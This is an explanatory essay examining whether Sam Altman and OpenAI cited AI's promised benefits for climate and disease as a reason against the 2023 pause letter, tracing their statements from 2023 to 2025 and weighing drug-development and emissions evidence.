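# Sam Altman and OpenAI on AI's promise for climate and disease as a reason not to pause

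## The 2023 pause letter and how Altman and OpenAI answered it

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Since 2023 he has said that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will help people deal with climate change and cure disease, and readers often take these promises as an argument against pausing AI development. The benefits could be a reason to build AI at all, to reject a permanent halt, or to reject even a pause of a few months. Someone who wants AI for its cures can still favour a six-month pause, so it matters which of these claims Altman and OpenAI made.

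OpenAI was founded in 2015, and its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at about human level or above, though OpenAI has called the term weakly defined. Altman's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) described the company's structure at the time, in which a nonprofit controlled a subsidiary that could pay its investors, including Microsoft, only up to a fixed cap. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general AI models of its time.

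### The terms of the letter

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank active since 2014 that works on large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) about a week after that release. The open letter, dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to cover every key developer. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared, independently audited safety protocols to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed, and the number of signatures eventually passed 31,000.

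The Future of Life Institute wanted something narrower than the halt to AI development that much of the press described. Its staff explained the limits nine days later in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). General research and development could continue, as could the use of every system already on the market. The request applied only to the few companies able to train a model larger than GPT-4. The staff suggested using a threshold of compute, the computing power used to train a model, to decide which training runs counted. They also conceded that the governance measures they wanted would take longer than six months, but hoped that a pause would build the political will for them.

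The institute also addressed AI's benefits, writing in the letter that people could now enjoy a long "AI summer", reaping the rewards of existing systems while society adapted. In the FAQs, its staff cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted some recombinant DNA experiments agreed on rules for doing them safely. They said the halt led to faster progress in biotechnology afterwards because it built trust between scientists and the public. They also mentioned a 2022 case in which researchers working with a model meant to design medicines showed that the same model could also design new biochemical weapons.

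### The cost-of-delay argument

The case against a pause on grounds of lost benefits has three steps:

1. Advanced AI will bring large benefits, such as cures for diseases.
2. A pause postpones those benefits.
3. The lives or welfare lost in the meantime (the cost of delay) outweigh the safety that the pause buys.

This is a reconstruction. Neither Altman nor OpenAI set out all three steps in their main statements of 2023, although some of what they wrote comes close.

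Suppose, to illustrate the steps with made-up figures, that advanced AI will one day save a million lives a year, and that a six-month pause delays the whole of this benefit by six months. The pause would then lead to 500,000 deaths that AI could have prevented. About eight billion people are alive, so a pause that lowered the chance of a catastrophe killing everyone by one in 16,000 would save the same number on average. On these figures, the argument against pausing succeeds if the pause reduces the risk by less than that. The result depends heavily on the length of the delay assumed in the second step. If six months without new training runs delayed the cures by only a week, the number of deaths would fall to about 19,000.

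A permanent stop is easier to argue against than a six-month pause, because it would give up all the benefits that depend on further development. Anyone who thinks those benefits are worth the risks has a reason to reject a permanent stop, whatever they think of a pause.

### "Planning for AGI and beyond"

On 24 February 2023, a month before the letter, OpenAI published its plans in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. This was the closest the company came in 2023 to arguing that delaying AI would do harm by postponing its benefits. OpenAI wrote that AGI could increase abundance, speed up the world economy and aid scientific discovery, but also carried a serious risk of misuse, accidents and social disruption. Because the upside was so great, the company did not think it "possible or desirable for society to stop its development forever".

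As the last word of that sentence shows, OpenAI was citing the benefits only as a reason not to stop permanently. Elsewhere in the post, it wrote favourably about temporary limits. It said developers might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and the most advanced projects might agree to limit the growth of the compute they used. It wanted public standards for when a developer should stop a training run. It also thought a slower approach to very powerful AI would be easier to make safe, and that coordination among developers "to slow down at critical junctures will likely be important".

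OpenAI called AI that can accelerate science a special case, "perhaps more impactful than everything else", and immediately raised the worry that AGI might accelerate its own progress and change the world surprisingly quickly. An AI system able to do the research behind new medicines may also be able to do AI research. This complicates any simple weighing of cures against safety, because on OpenAI's own account developers may most need to slow down when the largest scientific benefits come within reach.

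OpenAI gave different reasons for continuing development in the present. It argued that a gradual transition is safer than a sudden one, and that releasing a series of steadily stronger systems gives people and institutions time to adapt. It added that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. These are arguments that continued development makes AI safer, and whether they are right doesn't depend on AI ever curing a disease.

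Before GPT-4 came out, Scott Alexander, who often writes about AI risk, replied in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He compared the post to an imaginary statement in which ExxonMobil promises to do everything environmentalists ask once climate change becomes a real threat, but keeps selling oil in the meantime. His main objection was that OpenAI was "burning timeline", meaning that each advance, even a harmless chatbot, brought dangerous AI closer and left researchers less time to learn how to control it. He noted that the expected date of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in most fields) on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved from about 2043 to 2031. That cut the time for such research from twenty years to eight, although he suspected that the forecasters had overreacted.

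He also thought that gradualism, taken seriously, implied a slower schedule than OpenAI's. A company that wanted society to adapt gradually would wait until people had adjusted to one system and researchers had learned what they could from it before releasing the next. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in late November, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February and was about to announce GPT-4.

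Alexander then suggested better arguments that OpenAI might have had in mind. Perhaps careful developers should build up a lead now and use it for safety work later, when the systems available for study will be closer to the dangerous ones. Perhaps fast research now would use up the easy improvements and make a sudden jump less likely later. Or an early scare might prompt governments to act while there was still time. He doubted all of this, since OpenAI's rivals had caught up within months and the plan needed too many people to behave well at the last moment. His best case for speed rested on the timing of safety work, and none of these arguments concerned cures or other benefits lost through delay. He asked OpenAI to set firm triggers in advance for when it would change course.

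In its March letter, the Future of Life Institute quoted OpenAI's sentence about independent review and limits on compute, and added, "We agree. That point is now." OpenAI and the institute both accepted that developers might have to slow down, but disagreed about whether the time had come.

### OpenAI's and Altman's replies in April

OpenAI published *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) on 5 April. Journalists differed over what had prompted it. Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI Opens Up Against AI Safety* called the post OpenAI's answer to the pause letter. SiliconANGLE's *Amid ‘hallucinations,’ OpenAI details how it’s striving to improve the accuracy* (2023) connected it with President Biden's call a few hours earlier for AI developers to take responsibility for the safety of their products. OpenAI mentioned neither the letter nor a pause in the post, so the link to the letter is an inference,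 though a reasonable one given the date.

The benefits OpenAI named there were modest. Users had told the company that ChatGPT made them more productive and creative and helped them learn. OpenAI did not mention climate or disease. It wrote that it had waited more than six months to release GPT-4 while it worked on safety, and that future systems might need longer. It added that governments and developers would have to make sure that nobody anywhere in the world cut corners to get ahead.

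The pause proposed in the letter was also six months, but the institute wanted developers not to train the next model, whereas OpenAI had held back one it had already trained. A delay before release protects the public from faults found in testing. It doesn't address dangers that arise inside the laboratory or slow the race to train larger models, which was the institute's chief complaint. It does, however, cause a more direct loss of benefits, because it keeps a finished product from people who could be using it. OpenAI accepted that loss for GPT-4 and wrote that it might accept a larger one.

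Altman spoke about the letter on 13 April, by video link to an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to Business Insider's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2023), he said, "There's parts of the thrust that I really agree with," and gave the long testing of GPT-4 as an example of proper care. He added that safety standards would have to rise as AI became more capable. Fox News' *Elon Musk to Tucker Carlson*, which also covered the event, quotes him calling for caution and more rigour but doubting that the letter was "the optimal way to address it".

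SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted Altman as saying the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He complained that an earlier version had said OpenAI was training GPT-5. He called the letter "sort of silly" in that respect, because OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. He also said that OpenAI was building additions to GPT-4 that raised safety issues of their own. He does not object in any of these reports that a pause would delay cures or any other benefit. The closest he came was to defend releasing imperfect systems so that people could learn about "the upsides and the downsides" for themselves.

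### The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023

Climate and cancer came up a month later, when Altman testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, raised the subject first, listing cures for cancer and better models of climate and weather among AI's promises. Altman then said in his opening statement that OpenAI was building tools that could one day "address some of humanity's biggest challenges, like climate change and curing cancer". He acknowledged in the next sentence that the company's systems could not yet do these things.

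Altman was explaining why OpenAI exists, and he claimed that the benefits are a reason to build AI. He did not connect this claim with a pause. His longer written testimony gave more everyday examples of present benefits, such as a tutor for students and a tool that describes the surroundings of blind users. The example closest to medical research was a platform on which scientists could collaborate in oncology. He told the senators that the benefits of the tools already released "vastly outweigh the risks", but this was a judgement about GPT-4 and its predecessors, not the systems that the institute wanted to stop.

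Altman also asked for regulation, suggesting that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models above a certain level of capability. When Senator Peter Welch compared this with the licence a nuclear reactor needs, Altman called it a great analogy. Waiting for a licence to develop a model could, in a bad case, have delayed AI's benefits by months or years, but Altman evidently thought the safety was worth the delay. His view of regulation later changed. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of a May 2025 Senate hearing opens with a report that he and other executives urged a hands-off approach.

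Near the end of the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley asked whether the people calling for a six-month moratorium were right. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the letter, answered first. He said the signatories had asked for a ban only on systems of the order of GPT-5, not on AI research in general. He himself preferred to hold back large-scale releases until developers could make a good case that a system was safe.

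Hawley then asked Altman if he would stop further development for six months or longer. Altman replied that OpenAI had waited more than six months before releasing GPT-4, was not training GPT-5, and had no plans to start in the next six months. But he thought "the frame of the letter is wrong". He said the important things were audits, safety standards that a model must pass before training, and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system do harm. He asked whether, after a six-month pause, everyone would pause for another six or come up with some rules then. He wanted to build on the standards OpenAI had used for GPT-4 rather than have "a calendar-clock pause". He expected that developers would sometimes find something they did not understand and would need to stop, "but we don't see that yet, never mind all the benefits".

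Those last five words are the only mention of benefits in the answer. "Never mind" here most likely means "to say nothing of", so Altman was adding the benefits as a further reason to continue, besides the absence of any warning sign. He only hinted at the claim that benefits are a reason not to pause, even temporarily. He did not say which benefits he meant or how long a pause would delay them, and he did not weigh them against safety. When Hawley asked what he did not see yet, Altman returned to risk, saying that OpenAI saw nothing so worrying that it should not train the next model, but adding "that may happen."

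His remarks about the schedule further weaken the reading that he opposed the pause because it would delay AI's benefits. If OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 within six months, a six-month pause beginning that day would not have delayed its schedule. It could still have delayed OpenAI's competitors, or OpenAI itself if its plans had changed, but Altman did not argue that the letter would deprive patients of cures, and he was in a poor position to do so.

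No one else at the hearing opposed a pause on those grounds either. Christina Montgomery of IBM was unsure how practical a pause would be. Blumenthal warned that the rest of the world, including adversaries, would not wait. Senator Cory Booker pointed out that there was no organization to enforce a pause and said, "Nobody's pausing." Marcus, who had signed the letter to draw attention to the problem, agreed that a pause was unrealistic.

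### Calendar pauses and conditional pauses

Altman's phrase about the clock points to the difference between a calendar pause and a conditional one. A calendar pause lasts for a fixed period, like the six months in the letter, while a conditional pause begins when a danger sign appears and ends when developers meet a safety test. In 2023 Altman rejected the calendar pause and said he expected conditional ones.

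He had a fair point about the end date, because a safety problem may take longer than six months to solve and a fixed pause could end before then. The Future of Life Institute had an answer to his question about what developers should do during the pause, which was to write the shared protocols, but it had set no test for when they could resume. It later moved towards conditions, and its *Statement on Superintelligence* of September 2025 calls for a ban until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, along with strong public support.

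A conditional pause is hard to start because somebody has to say in advance what the danger sign is, look for it, and stop when it appears, possibly while competitors carry on. At the hearing Altman described the sign only as something that developers do not understand. That is very loose for a technology whose makers, as Marcus told the senators, do not entirely understand how it works. A calendar pause is easier to check because everyone can tell whether it is happening. Alexander had noticed the lack of firm triggers in February's post and asked for them. OpenAI later adopted some, and in August 2026 it paused aspects of its development for two weeks after a model reached a risk threshold in its internal safety policy, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

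A month's delay harms patients waiting for a treatment as much under a pause triggered by a danger sign as under a fixed six-month pause, and the triggered pause could be shorter or much longer. Anyone who rejects the six-month pause because of lost benefits therefore has to explain why the same losses are acceptable once a danger sign appears. The obvious explanation is that a pause improves safety more at that point. That was in substance Altman's position, and it depends more on a judgement about risk in 2023 than on how large AI's benefits could be.

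### "Governance of superintelligence"

Six days after the hearing, Altman and two of OpenAI's other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought AI could conceivably exceed experts in most fields within ten years, and they took the possibility of existential risk seriously. They proposed an international authority, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear facilities, that could audit the most advanced projects and restrict how companies deploy their systems. On 30 May, Meyer (2023) reported in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* that Altman had also signed a public statement on the risk of extinction.

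They gave two reasons for building the technology despite such risks. They believed that it would lead to a much better world, and that stopping it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". They cited education, creative work and personal productivity as early signs of that better world. They also wrote that the world faces many problems it will need much more help to solve, but did not name climate change or disease.

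"Governance of superintelligence" also cites the benefits in its second reason. It argues that superintelligence would be hard to stop because its upsides are so tremendous, its cost falls every year, and more and more groups are building it. Preventing it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. Here the benefits explain why people will keep building superintelligence whatever anyone decides. This prediction depends on people expecting the benefits, so it would be just as strong if their hopes turned out to be false.

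Both reasons concern whether to build superintelligence and whether anyone could stop it permanently. Neither is an argument against a pause of several months, and a temporary halt by a few large developers would not obviously require global surveillance. The same post suggested that leading developers might agree to limit the annual growth of frontier AI capability to a certain rate. A binding limit of that kind would delay some benefits. The post included the limit among its first ideas for making the transition safely, and did not discuss what people would lose from the delay.

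## The promises of 2024 and 2025: fixing the climate and curing disease

Altman promised much more in 2024 and 2025 than he had at the 2023 hearing. He published *The Intelligence Age* (2024) on 23 September 2024 and *Three Observations* (2025) the following February. In May 2025 he returned to the Senate with a written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025). He published "The Gentle Singularity" in June and "Abundant Intelligence" in September on his blog (Altman, 2025). He did not mention a pause in any of the five texts, and most of the dates he gave were vague.

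| Text | Climate and disease | By when | Pausing or slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Intelligence Age* | "Fixing the climate"; better healthcare | "Eventually" | Nothing |
| *Three Observations* | A world that cures all diseases | No date | Expects some unpopular limits for safety |
| Senate testimony | Experiments on climate and health problems | Possibly 2026 | Nothing in writing; opposed slowing down when questioned |
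| "The Gentle Singularity" | AI that develops cures | No date | Puts safety work before wide access |
| "Abundant Intelligence" | Perhaps a cure for cancer | No date | Nothing |

### "The Intelligence Age"

Altman wrote that "astounding triumphs" such as fixing the climate, establishing a space colony and discovering all of physics would eventually become commonplace. He was more modest about medicine, where he expected better healthcare and AI assistants that coordinate a patient's treatment but did not promise cures.

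Altman gave a timeline only for superintelligence, which he thought might arrive in "a few thousand days" or might take longer. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, took this to mean sooner than many people expect. Futurism pointed out that the phrase could cover anything from 2,000 to 8,000 days. Counting from the day he published the essay, that range runs from early 2030 to the summer of 2046. Altman did not say how long after superintelligence the climate would be fixed.

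Altman expected these advances to come from scaling up deep learning, the method behind ChatGPT, which works better the more compute and data developers give it. He expected the improvement to continue until AI systems could help build their successors and speed up all of science. People would then need plenty of energy to carry out the resulting ideas. He didn't say whether AI would fix the climate by finding cheaper clean power, by removing carbon dioxide from the air or in some other way.

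A July 2022 post on Altman's blog suggests what he may have had in mind. It discussed Helion, a fusion company in which he had invested. If Helion could sell clean electricity at one cent per kilowatt-hour, he argued, people could capture carbon efficiently and would be all right even if they relied on gasoline for a while longer. That plan does not involve AI, so if cheap fusion fixes the climate, a pause in training frontier models would delay the fix only to the extent that those models speed up the engineering.

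In the essay, Altman asked for more chips and more energy. Without enough of both, he warned, AI would become a scarce resource that countries fight wars over and that mostly serves the rich. On risk, he wrote that the upside was so tremendous that "we owe it to ourselves, and the future" to work out how to navigate the dangers. This is a reason to build AI rather than abandon it for good, but a supporter of the 2023 letter could agree and still argue that a pause is one way to navigate the dangers.

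### The economics of "Three Observations"

In February 2025 Altman wrote that "we can now imagine a world where we cure all diseases". He gave no date for this, but he forecast that anyone in 2035 should be able to use as much intellectual capacity as everyone in the world had in 2025. He did not mention the climate, but he thought faster scientific progress might matter more than all the other effects of AGI.

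Most of the argument is economic. Altman claimed that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". A logarithm counts multiplications: in base 10, the logarithm of 100 is 2 and the logarithm of 1,000 is 3. As a formula, with *I* for intelligence, *R* for resources and *k* for a constant, the claim is

*I* ≈ *k* × log₁₀(*R*)

Suppose that *k* is 1, so every tenfold increase in resources adds one point of intelligence, and that a developer has spent $100 million on a model. These figures are invented, since Altman named no unit. The next three points would bring the developer's total spending to $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion, so they would cost an extra $900 million, $9 billion and $90 billion respectively.

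Altman combined this with claims about prices and value to conclude that spending should continue, though alone it looks like a reason to stop at some point.

He wrote that the price of using AI at a given level of ability falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that lower prices lead to much more use. As an example, he gave the price per token (a fragment of a word that a language model reads or writes), which fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that the cost of each unit of intelligence had fallen more than tenfold a year for five years. At that rate, the total fall would be more than 100,000-fold.

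Altman claimed that the value to society of steady gains in intelligence is "super-exponential", meaning that each additional point multiplies the value of AI by more than the previous point did. In the example above, if every point multiplied the value by ten, value would rise as fast as spending, and a dollar would always buy the same benefit. If successive points instead multiplied the value by ten, then 100, then 1,000, the benefit per dollar would stay level at first, then rise tenfold, then rise a further hundredfold. Altman therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

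He supported the three claims unevenly. For the logarithmic claim he cited scaling laws, measured regularities in how models improve with resources, and for the claim about falling cost he had OpenAI's own prices. He gave no figures for the claim about the value of intelligence, although his conclusion about investment depends on it.

Altman's claim about value could support an argument against a pause. If each gain in intelligence is worth far more than the last, most of the benefit lies in untrained models, which a pause would delay. Altman did not draw this conclusion. His claim about prices supports the other side, because developers could keep making existing abilities cheaper during a pause like the one proposed in the 2023 letter. At the rate he gave, the price of a given level of AI would fall by about two-thirds in six months. Some of that fall comes from newly trained models such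 as GPT-4o, so a ban on all training would slow it.

Altman also expected "some major decisions and limitations related to AGI safety that will be unpopular". He did not specify them, but a pause could be one. He then argued for giving individuals more control over the technology, because he feared that authoritarian governments would otherwise use AI for mass surveillance.

### The Senate testimony of May 2025

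Altman gave his nearest date for progress on climate and disease in a written statement to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025. He wrote that in 2026 AI "may unlock a new wave of scientific breakthroughs" by designing experiments on problems in climate, health and national security. He was confident that AGI would arrive during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029.

Altman went further when senators questioned him, according to the Tech Policy Press transcript. He told Tammy Duckworth that AI would at some point let scientists make a decade's progress in a year. When Edward Markey raised the electricity and water that data centres use, Altman replied that people had not dealt with climate change well enough on their own and that AI could help. In another exchange, he said that new energy supply would probably mean more natural gas in the short term, with advanced nuclear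 power and fusion later.

Altman had moved away from the licensing he suggested in 2023. Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be if the United States adopted a "heavy-handed prior approval" process like Europe's, and Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous." The question was loaded, but a licence is a form of prior approval, and Altman did not say he would accept a lighter version. He asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", and for one light federal framework instead of 50 sets of state rules. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether the industry could regulate itself, Altman said no. He explained that he had become more afraid of policy going too far as he learned more about how the world works.

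His main reason was competition with China. He thought American models were the best in the world, though not ahead by "a huge amount of time", and that if rules held American companies back, people would use a better product from somewhere else. This is a strong objection to a pause that binds only the United States. It is a much weaker objection to the pause the 2023 letter proposed, which would bind every key developer, though that would be far harder to arrange.

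Altman did make one argument about the harm of delay at the hearing. He said that Europe's long approval process means people there get new models and features some months later than people in other countries, which is "extremely painful to users". He was talking about waiting for a product, and did not extend the point to patients waiting for a cure.

### "The Gentle Singularity"

The singularity is an old name for the point at which AI begins to improve itself and technology changes too fast for anyone to foresee the results. Altman argued in June 2025 that this process had started and would feel gradual to those living through it. He predicted that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He reasoned that intelligence supplies ideas and energy allows people to carry them out, so people with plenty of both, along with good governance, could in theory have anything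 else.

He described several loops that would produce this abundance. Researchers already use AI to speed up AI research, and progress would be faster still if they could do ten years of it in one year or one month. The money that AI earns pays for more data centres. Robots might eventually build other robots, chip factories and data centres, and the cost of intelligence would then fall close to the cost of electricity. On disease, he wrote only that people amazed by AI's diagnoses soon wonder when it will develop the cures. He did not mention climate change, though he estimated that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours of electricity.

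This essay comes closer than the other four texts to accepting a delay. Altman suggested that the best path might be to solve the alignment problem first, which means guaranteeing that AI systems act on what people really want over the long term, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. Taken literally, this order implies that most people would have to wait for the benefits of superintelligence if alignment took longer than expected, but Altman did not say what developers should do if they could build superintelligence before they could align it.

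Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) summed up the thesis of Altman's essay as "AI is all upside". That leaves out the passage on alignment and his warning that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but he did give the benefits far more space than the dangers.

### Cancer or tutoring

In "Abundant Intelligence", Altman wrote that with 10 gigawatts of compute, AI might work out how to cure cancer, or how to give every student on earth a personal tutor. (One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) If compute is scarce, he wrote, people will have to choose which to put first, and "no one wants to make that choice, so let's go build". He wanted to build a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week, which he expected to take years.

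Of the five texts, this one comes closest to arguing that delaying AI would delay cures for disease. Altman argues that a cure for cancer may be within reach, that a shortage of chips and electricity could postpone it, and that people should therefore act quickly. But he was arguing against building too little. To use his argument against a pause, a reader has to add the claim, which he did not make, that the cure depends on a model developers have yet to train.

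Altman wanted compute both for training better models and for running them. A pause in training would delay a cure for cancer if finding it requires a better model, but not if an existing model could find it with enough computing power. In that case, a pause might even free some compute for the search. Altman made his hopes conditional on AI staying on its expected trajectory, which suggests he was thinking of better models. Even then, companies could keep building data centres during a pause in training.

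The choice between cancer and tutoring is also less stark than it sounds, because the same 10 gigawatts could serve one purpose and then the other. Scarcity would mean that one has to wait. Once Altman's factory was running at full speed, it would produce the next 10 gigawatts in ten weeks. Until then the wait could last years, which would matter a great deal to cancer patients. Its length depends on how much computing a cure needs, and Altman's "maybe" shows that he meant 10 gigawatts as an illustration, not an estimate. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, has written that the company's goal is "not simply more compute" but useful intelligence that people can afford.

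### Vague promises and commercial motives

*Altman's hazy AI utopia* (Axios, 2024) contrasted the bright future of "The Intelligence Age" with AI that still made things up, behaved unpredictably and cost a great deal to build and run. The complaint about haziness is fair and also applies to the later texts. In January 2025, for example, Altman wrote on his blog that "with superintelligence, we can do anything else", a claim that doesn't explain how.

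The promise that the climate will "eventually" be fixed is too vague for anyone to calculate how much harm a delay would cause. The essays can support the claim that AI's benefits may be very large, but they contain almost nothing about how many of those benefits a six-month pause would postpone, or for how long.

In *It's Time to Stop Taking Sam Altman at His Word*, Karpf (2024), who teaches media and public affairs at George Washington University, noted that OpenAI announced $6.6 billion in new funding, at a valuation of $157 billion, the week after "The Intelligence Age" came out. The company was reportedly spending about $7 billion a year, far more than it earned. Karpf concluded that OpenAI's main product was stories, and that such stories "keep regulators and regular people sidelined" while entrepreneurs and investors build empires. This link between the promises and holding off regulation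 is drawn by Karpf, not Altman.

The timing is weak evidence about motive. Investors do not usually settle a deal of that size in a week, so the essay probably did little to bring in the money. Altman's own words are better evidence. In "Abundant Intelligence" he called more compute "the literal key to increasing revenue" and said OpenAI would soon explain how it planned to pay for its data centres. At the 2025 hearing, while arguing that American companies had to win with their products, he admitted that he was "talking my book a little bit", which means promoting something one has a financial stake in.

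The best reply to the critics is that Altman had been making such claims for years. The Algorithmic Bridge recalled his 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything", in which he predicted growing wealth and abundance from AI. Even the technology journalist Steven Levy, in a column that LeadingAge Ohio reposted as *No, Sam Altman, AI Won’t Solve All of Humanity's Problems* (2024), wrote that Altman had been "nothing but consistent across countless interviews". So he probably didn't make up the promises for the 2024 funding round. His consistency doesn't remove the conflict of interest, since he was already running OpenAI in 2021.

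Altman's stake in OpenAI's success is a good reason not to accept his forecasts on his word alone, but it has no bearing on whether AI will cure cancer. Similarly, a drug company profits from its medicine whether or not the medicine works, and regulators look at trials to decide whether it does.

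## Whether a pause would delay cures and emission cuts

Rentosertib is an experimental drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and kills about half of patients within two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to choose the protein the drug blocks and then to design the drug. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in a phase 3 trial, the large final test before a company applies for approval. The drug's history shows which parts of medical research AI has sped up, and therefore what a pause in training frontier models might slow.

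### Eleven years for one lung drug

Insilico found its target at the end of 2019. Its program PandaOmics combined data from patients' tissue with evidence from the scientific literature and ranked the proteins that a drug might block. The enzyme TNIK, which nobody had studied as a target for this disease, came first. A second program, Chemistry42, generated molecules to fit a pocket in the enzyme, and chemists made and tested a selection. The early ones bound tightly to TNIK, but they dissolved poorly and the liver broke them down too fast, so the team reworked them. Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024) report in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that it took roughly 18 months to get from finding the target to choosing a candidate drug.

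Without AI, this stage often takes several years. In *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026), Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said his company's record was 9 to 18 months, but that "after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic".

A phase 1 trial first tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy people. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, then reported the start of phase 2 trials in China and the United States. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the Chinese phase 2a trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 71 patients to four groups of about 18. For 12 weeks, three groups took different doses of the drug and the fourth took a placebo, all alongside their usual medicines.

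The researchers measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients taking 60 milligrams of the drug once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*. This is promising, but the groups were small, 12 weeks is short for a disease that lasts years, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety. Phase 3 should give a much firmer answer, with 320 patients taking the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks.

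The dates after September 2026 in this table are Insilico's own schedule, as Proffitt reported it.

| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| From target to candidate drug | End of 2019 to mid-2021 | 18 |
| Laboratory safety tests and phase 1 | Mid-2021 to April 2023 | 22 |
| Phase 2a, up to the first results | April 2023 to November 2024 | 19 |
| Preparation for phase 3 | November 2024 to September 2026 | 22 |
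| Phase 3, up to the first results | September 2026 to December 2029 | 39 |
| Application and approval | December 2029 to September 2030 | 9 |

If everything goes well, rentosertib will reach the market 129 months, or almost 11 years, after Insilico found the target. The stage that AI shortened took 18 of those months.

Insilico had its candidate before ChatGPT existed. PandaOmics and Chemistry42 are AI tools, each built for one kind of task. PandaOmics includes some transformers, the type of model behind ChatGPT, but the 2023 letter called only for a halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. A pause on those terms would not have delayed this drug, no matter when it began.

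### What frontier models add to medical research

A drug project that began in 2019 is weak evidence about what frontier models can do now. OpenAI has reported stronger results from its own work. In August 2025 it described a project with Retro Biosciences, a company in which Altman has invested. GPT-4b micro, a small model trained on protein data, redesigned proteins that turn adult cells back into stem cells. In laboratory dishes, the new versions raised the markers of that change more than 50-fold compared with the natural proteins. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had made a standard method for copying DNA 79 times as efficient.

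The GPT-5 result is the better evidence against a pause because it came from a general frontier model. GPT-4b micro is a specialised tool, but OpenAI built it from its general models, which suggests a long pause would eventually hold back some specialised tools too. Both experiments sped up laboratory work, but neither tested a medicine in people.

If a pause delays a drug's discovery by six months, patients get the drug six months late, even if the trials take nine years. Slow trials reduce that delay only when candidate drugs have to queue for patients, hospitals or money, since a drug found later then spends less time in the queue. There may be such a queue for lung fibrosis, because Insilico expects to need 26 months to enrol its 320 patients.

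Stronger AI could also shorten trials. Finding suitable patients faster would help, since Insilico expects enrolment to take more than twice as long as each patient's treatment. Ren and colleagues note that a badly chosen target often leads to failure in phase 2, years later, so better predictions would save companies some of those years. But a trial that follows patients for 52 weeks can't finish sooner unless regulators accept an earlier sign of benefit. Even the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who makes the most detailed published case for moving fast, doubts that AI just short of AGI would lower death rates quickly. He writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that new treatments must pass through long trials and then reach patients around the world.

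### Climate change and the shortage of political will

Temple (2024), a journalist at MIT Technology Review, answered Altman's promise of "fixing the climate" by arguing that "sunk costs, development obstacles, and inertia" hold back progress more than a lack of ideas does. Nuclear plants, wind turbines, solar farms and batteries can already clean up the electricity supply, he wrote, yet fossil fuels still produced 60% of American power. People have spent trillions of dollars on power plants, steel mills, boilers and cars that still work, and few will scrap them voluntarily. People also oppose new wind farms and stricter laws that would hurt their finances or spoil their view. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence Won't Solve Climate Change* makes much the same case.

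Temple conceded that some technical problems remain, such as making fertiliser and flying planes cleanly at a competitive price, and that cheaper clean technology makes the politics easier. So AI could still help, but his objection weakens the claim that a short pause would do much harm. Existing clean technology is still waiting for permits, investment and political support, so an invention that arrives six months later may lose little of its effect.

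The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that wide use of existing AI applications could cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, roughly 5% of the total from energy. These applications do jobs such as running factories and buildings more efficiently, and a pause in frontier training would not stop their use. The agency did not count possible breakthroughs, and it warned that nothing yet ensured such wide use. Even if a pause delayed the entire saving by six months, the extra 0.7 billion tonnes would equal about a week of the world's emissions from energy.

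In *Green and intelligent*, Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) estimated a larger saving of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, from electricity, meat and dairy, and cars. They expected AI and data centres to add 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes. Part of the saving depends on better meat substitutes and batteries, so stronger models might matter more here than in the agency's estimate. It also depends on people buying these products.

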